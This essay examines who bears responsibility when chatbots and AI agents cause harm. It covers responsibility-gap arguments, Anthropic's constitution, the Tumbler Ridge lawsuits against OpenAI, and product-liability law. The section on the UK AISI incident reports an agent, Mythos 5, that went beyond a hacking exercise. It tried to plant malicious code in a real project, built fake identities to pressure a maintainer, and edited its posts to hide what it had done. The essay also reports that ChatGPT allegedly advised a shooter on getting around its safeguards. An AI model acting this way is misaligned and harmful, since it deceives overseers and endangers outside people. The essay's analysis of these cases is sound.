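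Language models respond to reasons less well under pressure. The trained models that Yao and colleagues studied often dropped a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. People give way to pressure too, and responding weakly to reasons still counts as responding to them. But the finding makes it harder to tell, in any one case, whether a model changed its answer because of a good argument or because the user insisted.

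Critics who deny that models understand anything often call them "stochastic parrots", a phrase Emily Bender and colleagues introduced in 2021 for systems that string likely words together without regard to meaning. Bertina and Shakeri rely on this description to argue that models have no capacity for honesty or responsibility. But the fact that a model produces text by predicting the next word doesn't by itself show what its network has to represent to predict well.

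The kind of understanding that is important for blame is a grasp of why a harm matters. This is why philosophers disagree about psychopaths. A psychopath can recite the rule against murder, but some philosophers think he cannot be fully to blame if he sees it only as a rule that other people care about. A language model can explain why murder is wrong, but nobody knows whether anything inside it amounts to caring. Anyone who excuses the psychopath for this reason should probably excuse the model too, and anyone who blames him needs some other reason to excuse the model.

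### A model that attacked a real project

An AI agent is a model connected to software that lets it run programs and use the internet, so unlike a chatbot, it can do harm directly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, saw this happen in July 2026. Its *Incident Report* describes a hacking exercise in which agents had to find protected data in a simulated network. AISI ran the exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent went beyond the exercise and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

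In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to approve the code. When someone challenged the code in public, it edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) calls the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The conduct also counts against Monti's claim that language models cannot reason about mutual mental states, since a fake supporter is useful only for changing what someone else believes.

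The model's output led to the attempted harm without a human decision in between, and nobody had told the model to deceive anyone. But AISI had set the goal, left internet access open and switched off the developers' misuse filters, and it had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, a faulty prompt implied that the task had no legitimate solution, though the model also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, blames the testers for the failure common to this and similar incidents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American for *AI agents went rogue again*.

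Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs and behaved properly in the other 34. This variation would be evidence that the model controlled its actions only if it came from something like weighing reasons. A die also lands on different numbers without controlling how it lands. The model's behavior may instead have varied because the prompts differed and because a model picks its words partly at random.

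The evidence on what the model knew is more puzzling. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the situation in simulations. The model often wrote, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the test, and often it wrote nothing about possible harm. It frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when the researchers asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) also reports that telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make attacks less frequent.

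In a person, this would look like bad faith. An accountant who tells himself, without evidence, that the invoices he is forging belong to a training exercise cannot plead ignorance. But the comparison depends on a single mind both answering the question and committing the act. A model's reply to a direct question and its next command in a long task are separate outputs, and training may improve one without improving the other. If so, Mythos 5 had the information but did not act on it, which would explain why telling it the truth made no difference. This would make the model a poorer candidate for blame but also more dangerous, because a developer could infer little about how it will behave from its correct answers about right and wrong.

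### What blaming a model would achieve

P. F. Strawson argued in 1962 that blame is part of how people relate to one another. Someone who resents an insult wants the other person to acknowledge it and to show better will in future. A chatbot apologises as soon as a user complains, but the apology changes nothing beyond that conversation unless the software stores it or the developer trains on it. The model also receives no information about what happens to a user after the messages stop, whether the user has died or lost interest.

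It is also unclear what one would be blaming. The same parameters may serve thousands of conversations at once, so deleting them to punish the model for encouraging an attack would also end unrelated conversations, such as one helping a student with algebra. Blaming a particular conversation would be more precise, but it is over by the time anybody investigates. In the AISI test, one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used. If these agents were copies of one model, it is hard to say whether there was one culprit or several.

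Another difficulty with blaming a model is that it may be impossible to punish. Robert Sparrow, who writes about military robots, argued in 2007 that nobody can punish a machine because it cannot suffer. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn similarly argue that losing credibility is not bad for chatbots, because chatbots have no interests. However, Askell and Carlsmith, in *Claude’s Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its Claude models, leave open the possibility that Claude has some kind of consciousness or moral status. But the capacity to suffer would not be enough to make a model blameworthy, since babies can suffer and are not blameworthy.

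Developers can correct a model without deciding whether it is to blame, as OpenAI did when it withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

### Advice that nobody stands behind

Even if a model cannot be to blame for a death, its words seem to create obligations. If a friend promises to drive you to hospital, he owes it to you in particular, and you can demand an explanation if he doesn't come. Philosophers call promises, statements, orders and advice "speech acts", because people do something by uttering them. In *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, Löhr argues that a chatbot appears to perform such acts although nobody bears the obligations that normally come with them. He calls this a speech act responsibility gap.

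The usual answer is that a chatbot speaks for somebody else. Philip Nickel wrote in 2013 that it is absurd to hold a computer system accountable for a promise, and that responsibility lies with people or companies, or with nobody. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel argued in 2022 that the engineers who design a system perform speech acts through it, as a client does through an agent.

Löhr accepts this for simple transactions. If a user orders chocolate through Alexa 2.0, an imagined future home assistant, and receives socks, Amazon owes the apology. But suppose the assistant promises to buy a new product when it comes out, then doesn't. Amazon's engineers find no fault in the program and explain that it is still learning the user's habits. Amazon never made the promise and cannot say why the assistant broke it. Löhr concludes that no person or company is responsible for such a promise, so we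 must either extend the idea of responsibility to chatbots, which he prefers, or admit that they don't really speak and that we have no words for what they do.

Much of this depends on the assistant continuing to learn after the sale. The models behind large chatbots normally keep the same parameters from one conversation to the next until the company releases an update. The company can therefore test the model it sells, which makes "It is still learning" a poor excuse. Löhr's second option is also less mysterious than he suggests, since people say that a clock tells the wrong time without thinking that it has lied to them. Fintan Mallory has defended another possibility, treating a chatbot's speech as make-believe, so that its promises are like those of a character in a play. This stops working when a user forgets that the speech is make-believe, as Jonathan Gavalas apparently did.

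A Canadian tribunal decided a simple case of this kind in 2024. Air Canada's chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after buying his ticket. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$650 in damages. The chatbot's words were easy to attribute to the airline because they described the airline's fares and appeared on its website. Responsibility is harder to assign when a general chatbot gives advice about a marriage or a grudge.

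A client can go back to a human adviser and ask for reasons, and a professional can lose a licence for bad advice. Bertina and Shakeri describe the chatbot user's situation as "advisory intimacy without a subject". They cite an experiment in which people compared ChatGPT's answers to 50 dilemmas from newspaper advice columns with the columnists' answers. The participants rated ChatGPT's advice as better, but still preferred to take their own problems to a human. Perhaps they wanted an adviser who could answer for the advice, though they may just have liked the idea of talking to a person.

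### The responsibility-gap argument

Löhr's gap concerns promises and statements that turn out false, and he says that the wrongs involved are mostly mild. The original argument, from Andreas Matthias in 2004, covers any harm by a machine that learns, and Sparrow applied a version of it to weapons three years later. It runs roughly as follows:

1. We can fairly blame a person for a harm only if that person had some control over what caused it and could have foreseen it.
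2. When a learning machine does harm, its makers and users may have lacked that control and foresight.
3. The machine is not a fit target of blame either.
4. So for some harms there is nobody whom we can fairly blame.

Matthias gave the example of a lift that learns the traffic patterns in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, at great cost. The manufacturer replies that the lift had changed its own program since installation, so nobody could have predicted what it would do.

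Sparrow imagined a weapon that chooses its own targets and commits an atrocity. He compared it to a child soldier, who acts too independently for an officer to control fully but is too young to be blamed. He held that a war can be just only if someone is responsible for the deaths in it, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons.

Most critics attack the second premise. Matthias himself allowed that the manufacturer might be to blame for selling the lift without a proper warning. A company controls whether it releases an unpredictable machine, just as a man controls whether he lets an untrained dog loose in a playground. The premise looks weak unless blame requires the man to foresee which child the dog will bite.

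In real cases, there is also usually a person who could have acted better. In 2018 an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Arizona, and many philosophers treated her death as an example of a responsibility gap. The human safety driver later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. The plea shows that the law could still hold a person responsible, though not that the driver deserved all the blame.

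Daniel Tigard argued in 2021 that there is no responsibility gap. He pointed out that responsibility takes several forms, including owing an explanation and facing consequences, and that people can hold the humans involved responsible in some of these ways, and perhaps the machine in some. Critics of the gap also suggest that if everybody took care, the harm was an accident, as when a healthy tree falls on a car, rather than evidence of a responsibility gap.

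In 2022, Peter Königs asked his opponents exactly when responsibility gaps occur and why they would be bad. He argued that strict liability would preserve companies' incentive to be careful even if nobody could blame them, so the law may not need blame to prevent the carelessness that some people fear. That reply is less satisfactory for a bereaved family that wants an admission of wrongdoing as well as money. Königs also doubted Sparrow's claim that a just war needs someone to blame for each wrongful death.

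Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant argued in 2024 that the first two premises set a standard that people also fail to meet. Psychologists have found that people often misjudge why they acted and invent reasons afterwards, much as Mythos 5 produced invalid justifications for its attacks. If patchy knowledge and control were a complete excuse, hardly anyone would be to blame. Vallor and Vierkant favour the view that people hold one another responsible partly to make each other better at responding to reasons, and that this practice can work with imperfect agents.

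They do think there is a gap, but they locate it in vulnerability to blame. A person who has done wrong can be hurt by blame and depends on the people who blame him, while a machine is not vulnerable in that way. This supports the third premise even if the second is false, since a model might become as good as people at recognising reasons and still have nothing at stake when someone holds it to account.

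The second premise was more believable for chatbots a few years ago than it is now. When ChatGPT appeared in 2022, its makers could perhaps have said they had no reason to expect a model to spend months confirming a user's delusions. That claim became harder to defend after Østergaard's warning in 2023 and OpenAI's own account of its flattering update. This kind of gap closes as people learn what can go wrong, and anyone who then releases a similar product has less excuse for not foreseeing the harm, though how much care a company owes is a separate question.

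### Anthropic's rule about direct and distant harm

In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to consider how directly it would cause a harm. Askell and Carlsmith list several factors that affect how much weight a possible harm should get, including its probability, its severity, the vulnerability of the people involved, whether the information is freely available anyway, and "whether Claude is the proximate cause of the harm". They explain the last factor as the difference between causing a harm directly and assisting a human who then causes it, and add that "it's not good to be a distal cause of harm" either.

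Elsewhere the constitution treats direct harms as generally worse than "facilitated harms that occur via the free actions of a third party". In its example, a locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar, though both may have done wrong. The constitution also holds Claude to a higher standard for unprompted actions than for instructed ones, just as a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments on his own initiative is more culpable than one who does so on the client's instructions.

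These distinctions resemble Hart and Honoré's, except that another person's free act reduces the weight of a harm without removing it. The constitution uses "proximate cause" more loosely than lawyers do. In law, someone who only provides an opportunity can be a proximate cause, like the decorator who left the house unlocked, which let a thief in.

If a free and sane adult uses a chatbot's answer to plan an attack, the rule gives that harm less weight than harm the model causes directly. If the user is deluded, he is not acting fully freely, so there is less reason for this discount, and his vulnerability calls for more care. If nobody asked for Gemini's alleged orders to Gavalas, they would fall under the stricter standard for unrequested behaviour. The discount would not apply to the attack on the software project, because no third party acted between the model and the maintainer. Anthropic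 wrote the document for its general-access models, so it may not have fully applied to Mythos 5.

The locksmith comparison leaves out scale. A locksmith may teach 20 people a year and can meet each of them, while a model may answer the same question for millions of people it cannot identify, so someone will almost certainly misuse the answer. The constitution notes elsewhere that Claude's errors can repeat across many conversations, which is a reason for it to treat each answer as a policy for everyone who might ask.

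Following the rule perfectly would not by itself make a model a responsible agent. Tax software follows rules about deductions, but we don't call it honest. A responsible person understands a rule's purpose and can tell when it doesn't fit the case. Askell and Carlsmith want something like this from Claude, since they explain their reasons and mostly prefer judgement to strict rules. If the training worked, that would be evidence that the model responds to moral reasons, which is one condition for blame. But a model's stated principles are not proof that it does. In the AISI test, Mythos 5 could often say that an attack would harm people and carry it out anyway.

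The constitution also asks Claude to avoid "being morally responsible for" actions and content whose risks clearly outweigh their benefits. Askell and Carlsmith explain that they use human terms because they expect Claude's reasoning to draw on human concepts, so the phrase is part of a method for shaping behaviour, not evidence that Claude can be morally responsible. The legal scholar Yuval Shany finds the document "full to the brim" with language that treats Claude as human, such as "care" and "understand" (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). Such language could mislead readers into thinking that responsibility has passed from the company to the model. If Claude gave someone harmful advice because the rule put too little weight on distant harms, the error would be in a text that people at Anthropic wrote and could change.

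## What the companies that make and run chatbots answer for

A company can be to blame for a chatbot's part in a killing even if the model itself cannot be. The company may have sold a badly designed product, neglected a risk it should have foreseen, or knowingly helped a particular user to harm someone. In public debate, people often treat these accusations as one, but each needs different evidence.

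### Design, carelessness and complicity

Courts mainly ask whether a product's design is as safe as an ordinary user would expect, or whether its dangers outweigh its benefits when a safer design was available. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a man who says his neighbours are poisoning him. His family could argue that nobody expects a product to do that, and that a version which questioned such claims would have been just as useful. The company could answer that a more sceptical chatbot would also question people whose neighbours really are harming them. Neither side needs to show what anyone at the company knew about this man.

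Negligence, the legal name for carelessness, concerns the company's conduct. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour, Judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as an inequality. Leaving out a precaution is careless if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss. Courts rarely put numbers into the formula, but it explains why a company has little excuse for leaving out a cheap safeguard against a likely death.

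Whether a company is complicit depends on its relation to somebody else's wrong. Christopher Kutz argued in *Complicity* (2000) that people share responsibility for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it, even if their own part makes no difference. He holds each of the thousands of airmen who bombed Dresden in 1945 accountable, although the city would still have burned if any one of them had not taken part. This principle does not apply to a company whose chatbot answers a killer's questions, because the company does not intend to take part in a killing.

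Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin require less for complicity in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013). They think that someone can be complicit without sharing the wrongdoer's purpose, if they voluntarily contribute to the wrong and know, or should know, that they are doing so. One of their main cases is the refugee camps in Zaire after the Rwandan genocide, where aid agencies fed the refugees although they knew that the killers controlled the camps and were taking some of the food. Lepora and Goodin also hold that complicity can be justified, in this case because innocent refugees needed the food. A chatbot company could make a similar argument about its many harmless users, but it can usually cut off one dangerous user without abandoning the rest.

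American law requires more for complicity than Lepora and Goodin do. In Twitter v. Taamneh (2023), relatives of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub sued Twitter, Google and Facebook for aiding and abetting the attack. The companies knew the group used their sites, and their software recommended its posts to people likely to be interested. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim because the companies had treated the group like any other user and given the attack no deliberate help. By that reasoning, a chatbot company isn't complicit merely because it knows some of its users are dangerous. It would have a much weaker defence if it knew of a particular user's plan and its chatbot kept answering questions about that plan.

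### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

On 10 February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and younger brother at their home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before shooting herself, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The attack injured another 27 people.

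OpenAI had closed her ChatGPT account eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), a vice president of the company, told Canada's minister for artificial intelligence in a letter that an automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff then reviewed it to decide whether she had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The Decoder reports that she had described scenes of gun violence over several days and that about a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police. Management decided against it. A spokesperson said her activity did not meet the company's threshold, a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

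She then opened a second account. OpenAI had a system for catching banned users who return, but O'Leary writes that the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public. It then gave the account to the police.

The people suing OpenAI describe the decision in June more harshly. They allege that the automated system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and attack planning", that a safety team recommended telling the police, and that company leaders vetoed this to protect OpenAI's reputation. They also allege that the decision lay with Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved and "completely untrue" that the people who make these decisions do not put safety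 first. OpenAI accepts that its staff considered a referral, but the parties disagree about what the staff recommended, who overruled them and why.

In April 2026 Sam Altman wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" that OpenAI had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient" (The Next Web, 2026). Later that month, victims and families filed seven suits in a federal court in California. One, on behalf of Maya Gebala, a badly wounded 12-year-old, alleges that OpenAI also failed to act when the shooter opened a second account (Michigan Public, 2026).

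Thirty more people who were at the school sued OpenAI in September, bringing the total to 37 claims (Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI*). Eby blamed OpenAI for the new suits, saying it had walked away from mediation (Winnipeg Free Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026)).

British Columbia has since sued OpenAI too, also alleging that its leaders rejected an internal recommendation to notify the police, according to Law360's *British Columbia Joins In Blaming OpenAI In School Shooting*. Before suing, the province said it wanted to hold OpenAI "and its decision-makers" accountable and to secure support for rebuilding, including a new school (Government of British Columbia (2026)). In *British Columbia Is Suing OpenAI. Winning Is the Hard Part*, the lawyer Kyla Lee says the province's legal theory is new and faces real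 obstacles. One likely obstacle is that many American courts do not let a government recover the cost of ordinary public services from whoever made them necessary.

No court has ruled on whether OpenAI is liable in the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting. In September the company argued that the cases belong in British Columbia because they concern the province's police, mental-health treatment, firearms regulation and schools (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to let OpenAI keep the shooter's chat logs secret, though she allowed the parties to black out guidance on weapons and references to other people. She called ChatGPT's replies to someone who said she was a minor with mental health problems a "central issue" in the cases.

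Four days later, OpenAI's fuller defence became public. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report, the company denies that it had any legal duty to alert the police and accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. The company also says that ChatGPT refused the shooter's requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times.

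### ChatGPT's replies and OpenAI's silence

The plaintiffs blame OpenAI for what ChatGPT wrote and for not reporting what the company knew. Either claim could succeed without the other. OpenAI might have been wrong not to call the police even if ChatGPT had refused every request. If ChatGPT had helped with an attack in a conversation that no software flagged, the company would have had nothing to report, but the product might still have been defective.

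The evidence about the replies is mixed. The magazine Mother Jones reported that ChatGPT praised a weapon accessory the shooter had made as "super cute", later advised her on improving it, and told her how to get around its safeguards. Like the referrals in Adam Raine's case, OpenAI's count of refusals doesn't rule out harmful replies. It may even help the plaintiffs, because a company can count refusals automatically, without reading the conversations.

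The plaintiffs also allege that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content. OpenAI replies that she complained about the new version, said she would switch to another company's AI, and then cut her use of ChatGPT by over 90%. If so, ChatGPT probably had less influence on her in the final months before the attack. But this also suggests that OpenAI could build a version that put her off, and the plaintiffs can ask why the company did not release it sooner.

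The complaint that OpenAI stayed silent depends on what the police would have done with a report. They had already visited the family's home over mental-health concerns, and had once seized guns there and later returned them. After a report from OpenAI, they might have checked again who had access to guns, or they might have filed it as one more concern about someone they already knew. The effect of a single visit could also have worn off in the eight months between the ban and the attack. A court would have to decide whether a report would more likely than not have saved the victims.

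The victims and families accuse OpenAI of aiding and abetting the shooter, but the timing also makes complicity hard to prove. Complicity requires knowledge and contribution at the same time. In June 2025 OpenAI's staff knew about the user, and the company stopped serving her. She then used ChatGPT through the second account, but no public evidence so far shows that anybody at OpenAI knew who she was. Failing to report her was an omission, which normally counts as contributing to someone else's crime only if there was a duty to act. Negligence fits these facts better because it covers what a company should have found out.

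O'Leary wrote in the letter that OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible, so a user no longer has to mention a target, a means and a time. She also wrote that OpenAI would report the same account if it found it today. American courts usually don't accept safety improvements made after an injury as proof of negligence, since companies would otherwise hesitate to make them. But the letter, written 16 days after the shooting, dates the work on the criteria to "several months ago", so OpenAI may have changed them before the attack. If so, it could have rechecked the accounts it had recently banned for violence, which would have been far less work than monitoring every user.

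### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

Most U.S. states do not legally require bystanders to rescue a stranger or report a danger, but therapists are an exception. In 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at the University of California that he was going to kill a young woman. The campus police questioned him and let him go. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. In 1976 the Supreme Court of California held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient is seriously dangerous must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

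OpenAI argues that it does not have the same "special duty to warn as a psychotherapist". Comparing it to a therapist is weak in some ways, because a therapist has training, knows the patient and treats perhaps a few dozen people at a time. But many people confide in ChatGPT as they would in a therapist, and in this case employees read the messages and assessed the danger.

Even a therapist's duty might not have covered this shooting. In 1980 the same court heard a case against a county that had released a boy from custody although he had threatened to kill some young child in his neighbourhood. Within a day he killed a five-year-old. The court held that the county had no duty to warn the police or local parents, because the boy had not threatened any identifiable child. Unless Van Rootselaar named her victims or her school, OpenAI can rely on that decision, at least if the cases stay in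 California.

The plaintiffs can avoid this problem by arguing that OpenAI helped create the danger. Someone who does that usually has a duty to take reasonable care about it, even without a special relationship. If ChatGPT's replies made the shooter more dangerous, OpenAI had more reason to act on what its staff had seen. The complaint about the replies therefore supports the complaint about OpenAI's silence, although the two concern different conduct.

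The moral case for reporting is simpler. A shopkeeper who hears a customer describe shooting people, and takes it seriously enough to ban him, should probably call the police even if the law doesn't require it, because the ban does little to protect anyone outside the shop. OpenAI's best reply is that a company with a billion users cannot act on every alarming message as a shopkeeper would.

### Privacy and false alarms

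*Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026) concludes that no Canadian or American law required OpenAI to report the account. The US Stored Communications Act generally bars communication services from giving users' messages to the government, except in an emergency that threatens someone's life. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applies to ChatGPT. If the Act doesn't apply, OpenAI can't use it to justify not reporting the account, but users can't rely on it to protect their chats either. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) warns that companies keep chats as records and can choose to disclose them.

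If companies widely reported users to the police, they would send officers to many harmless people. Suppose that 20 users in a billion are planning an attack. Software flags 18 of them, along with one in 10,000 of everyone else, or about 100,000 people. About one in 5,600 flagged users is planning an attack. Suppose human reviewers then clear 99% of the harmless people and, by mistake, a fifth of the attackers. The company would still refer about 1,000 harmless people and 14 attackers to the police, or one attacker in about 70 referrals.

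Hand's formula favors reporting people on the reviewed list but not those on the unreviewed one. Suppose each referral costs $10,000 in police time and distress, the police stop half of the attackers they hear about, and an attack kills eight people whose lives we value at $10 million each. Reporting a person on the unreviewed list prevents an expected loss of about $7,200, less than the cost of the referral. Reporting a person on the reviewed list prevents about $570,000. The numbers are invented, but they show how reporting every flag could be unreasonable while reporting the cases that still worry trained reviewers is not, and OpenAI's staff had already reviewed Van Rootselaar's account.

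The $10,000 figure leaves out some serious harms. Police who expect a gunman may frighten or even shoot someone who was writing a thriller, or who has unwanted violent thoughts they would never act on. If people learn that chatbots report them, some will stop describing such thoughts, including a few whom a good reply might have calmed. A duty to report could also lead companies to report protesters if the government treats protest as violence.

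Van Dort proposes a compromise modelled on American child-protection law. When online companies discover child abuse material, they must already report it to a national centre, which passes the reports to the police. Large companies that don't can be fined up to $850,000. Van Dort wants a similar tipline for threats of violence, with independent experts deciding which reports to pass on. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires large platforms to tell the authorities promptly about content that suggests a serious threat to life. Van Dort admits her proposal may not settle cases like Tumbler Ridge, where the threat was not clearly imminent.

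Independent experts would at least have no corporate reputation to protect. But the child-protection law doesn't require companies to look for illegal material, and a similar rule for threats would give them a reason to stop looking. Anyone who wants companies to report threats to the police therefore also has to decide how much monitoring to require.

### Why a chatbot company differs from a novelist

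Voinea, Register and colleagues argue in *The Sorrows of Young Chatbot Users* (2026) that chatbot companies are responsible for harms that a novelist would not be responsible for, partly because the companies can monitor how people use their chatbots. The title refers to Goethe's novel *The Sorrows of Young Werther* (1774), whose hero kills himself. Some young men reportedly imitated him. Voinea and colleagues think people often treat chatbots as characters in a game of make-believe, and can be deeply moved by them while knowing they are not real.

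Their standard for moral responsibility requires that a reasonably careful person could have foreseen the harm and taken steps against it. Goethe controlled every word of his book, but after publication he could not see how people were reading it or change the copies they owned. Makers of online games can watch for harmful patterns of play and change the rules. Chatbot companies control individual sentences less than Goethe did, but they can watch conversations as they happen, spot replies that encourage self-harm and change the product for everyone. When the makers of the companion app Replika learned that its chatbots were sexually harassing users, they reduced the chatbots' capacity for erotic role-play.

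Voinea and colleagues add that companies make the fiction "leaky". When a chatbot remembers past conversations, appears in what looks like a messaging app and tells the user it missed her, it makes it easier for her to forget that she is talking to a machine. A company that designs its product this way can foresee that some users will forget. Voinea and colleagues think the company may have to withdraw the chatbot if grave harms keep recurring despite serious precautions.

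Chatbot companies and novelists differ in degree, since both can respond to new evidence of harm. Stephen King let his early novel *Rage* go out of print after several school shootings by boys who had read it, but that could affect only future readers. A chatbot company can change its next reply, even to someone in the middle of a crisis.

A company does not have a duty to monitor people just because it can. A telephone company could listen for murder plots, but few people would blame it for respecting its customers' privacy. A chatbot company differs because its product supplies half the conversation. That gives it a reason to check the product's replies, which it can partly do before release by testing the model on simulated users. It is less clear that the company must also assess every customer for signs of danger.

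Voinea and colleagues say in their abstract that companies are morally responsible when chatbot use leads to harm. Their argument supports the weaker claim in their conclusion, that a company's responsibility depends on whether it took reasonable steps against risks it could manage. A company that did so would not be to blame for a death that happened anyway.

The theory of make-believe fits a woman who pretends that a chatbot is her boyfriend, but not a student who asks when a building is busy, or a user like Jonathan Gavalas who has apparently stopped pretending. The main argument still holds in those cases, because foresight and control matter whether or not the user is pretending.

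Choosing not to monitor does not excuse a company, because the standard covers what a careful company could have foreseen as well as what this one noticed.

### Models that their makers cannot watch

Open-weight models are the hardest case for this argument because the developer, like Goethe, has a great deal of control before release and almost none once people have downloaded the model.

The developer may still have more to answer for than Goethe. A publisher can read a novel before printing it, but a developer can't read in advance every reply its model will write to people it will never hear of. A careful developer knows this before release, and knows that it won't be able to correct a mistake once the weights are out. It is therefore responsible mostly for how it trains and tests the model and for whether it releases the weights at all. A dangerous fault may be a stronger reason against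 publishing the weights than against offering the same model as a monitored service.

Open weights also have benefits. A clinic can run an open-weight model without sending patients' private information to a company, and outside researchers can study it, as some did to trace the origins of sycophancy. If developers had to answer for everything anyone did with a downloaded model, few would publish one. It seems fairer to hold them responsible for the risks they could have found by testing.

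Responsibility for monitoring a downloaded model passes from its developer to whoever runs it. A start-up that builds a companion app on such a model can read the logs and change the system prompt, so the argument of Voinea and colleagues applies to the start-up. If a man runs the model on his own computer, nobody else can see the conversation. If he removes the safeguards and then acts on the replies, he bears most of the blame. If a deluded person uses an unaltered copy, perhaps no one could have stepped in, though the developer could still be to blame for a fault it should have found before release.

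### Who has to prove what

In a negligence suit, the victim normally has the burden of proof, which may be hard to meet when the company has the logs, the test results and the only people who understand the model. California's AB 316, a 2026 law, stops defendants from blaming an AI system's autonomy but does not shift that burden. It also applies to anyone who modified the system, such as a start-up that retrains a downloaded model. In effect, the legislature decided that a responsibility gap, if there is one, should not protect a company in court.

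California's product liability law gives victims more help. Under a 1978 decision about a forklift-type loader, once a plaintiff proves that a product's design caused an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. A chatbot company would therefore have to justify the chatbot's flattery or long memory. The rule helps only if the courts treat ChatGPT as a product, and OpenAI disputes that it is one.

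The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, settles part of that dispute by counting software, including AI systems, as a product. Victims must show a defect, damage and a causal link, but they do not have to prove carelessness. A court can order the company to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume the defect, the causal link or both, provided the victim shows they are likely. The company can try to rebut the presumption.

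Under the directive, a company also can't reduce what it owes a victim merely because a third party's act contributed to the damage, so a killer's decision would not lower the award if a defect was also a cause. A manufacturer that controls a product's updates remains liable for defects that appear after the sale, which is close to what Voinea and colleagues argue on moral grounds. The directive doesn't cover free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for that product.

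It is unclear whether the directive covers a chatbot's words, because its preamble says information is not a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered a case about an Austrian newspaper that had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader followed the advice and hurt her foot. The court held, under the older directive, that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will probably argue that its chatbot's replies are information too. A victim could answer that the fault lies in the software that generates the replies, and that the newspaper had no such software.

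In September 2026 Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said he would push for criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid or abet crimes (WFSU News, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026). A conviction for aiding a crime ordinarily requires intent to help it succeed. Chatbot companies would rarely meet that requirement, but dropping it could lead to punishing companies that had taken reasonable care. A middle course would be to punish recklessness, such as releasing a model after tests had shown that it helps people plan attacks.

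U.S. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley proposed in 2025 to treat AI systems as products under federal law, which would make it easier to sue developers. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from the same year, would protect developers who publish certain information about their systems from some suits when professionals such as doctors use those systems. The bill would not apply to suits over a teenager's conversations with ChatGPT.

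An Illinois bill, SB 3444, went further in protecting developers. Under the bill, the makers of the largest models would not have been liable for disasters that killed or seriously injured at least 100 people, or caused at least a billion dollars in property damage, if they had published safety reports and had not caused the disaster intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill, which does not appear to have become law. It would not have affected the Tumbler Ridge suits, because that attack had too few victims.

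Under the Illinois bill, victims of the worst harms would have had no claim against a developer that was merely careless, though victims of smaller harms could still have sued. Supporters of such a shield can argue that a single catastrophe could bankrupt any developer, so the threat of a lawsuit adds little to its incentive to be careful, and that clear rules set in advance would work better. Since 1957, American law has also limited what nuclear reactor operators must pay after an accident, but it requires them to carry insurance so that there is money for the victims.

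## Institutions that act on a model's output

An army, a hospital or a government office that acts on a model's output usually has staff and procedures for checking it, and often a legal duty to do so. The law of war, for example, requires anyone who plans or decides on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that contains this wording, but it accepts that it must take feasible precautions to protect civilians.

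If a commander bombs a school because a computer lists it as a barracks, whoever supplied the false information may share the responsibility. But the commander's duty to verify the target makes it harder for him to plead ignorance.

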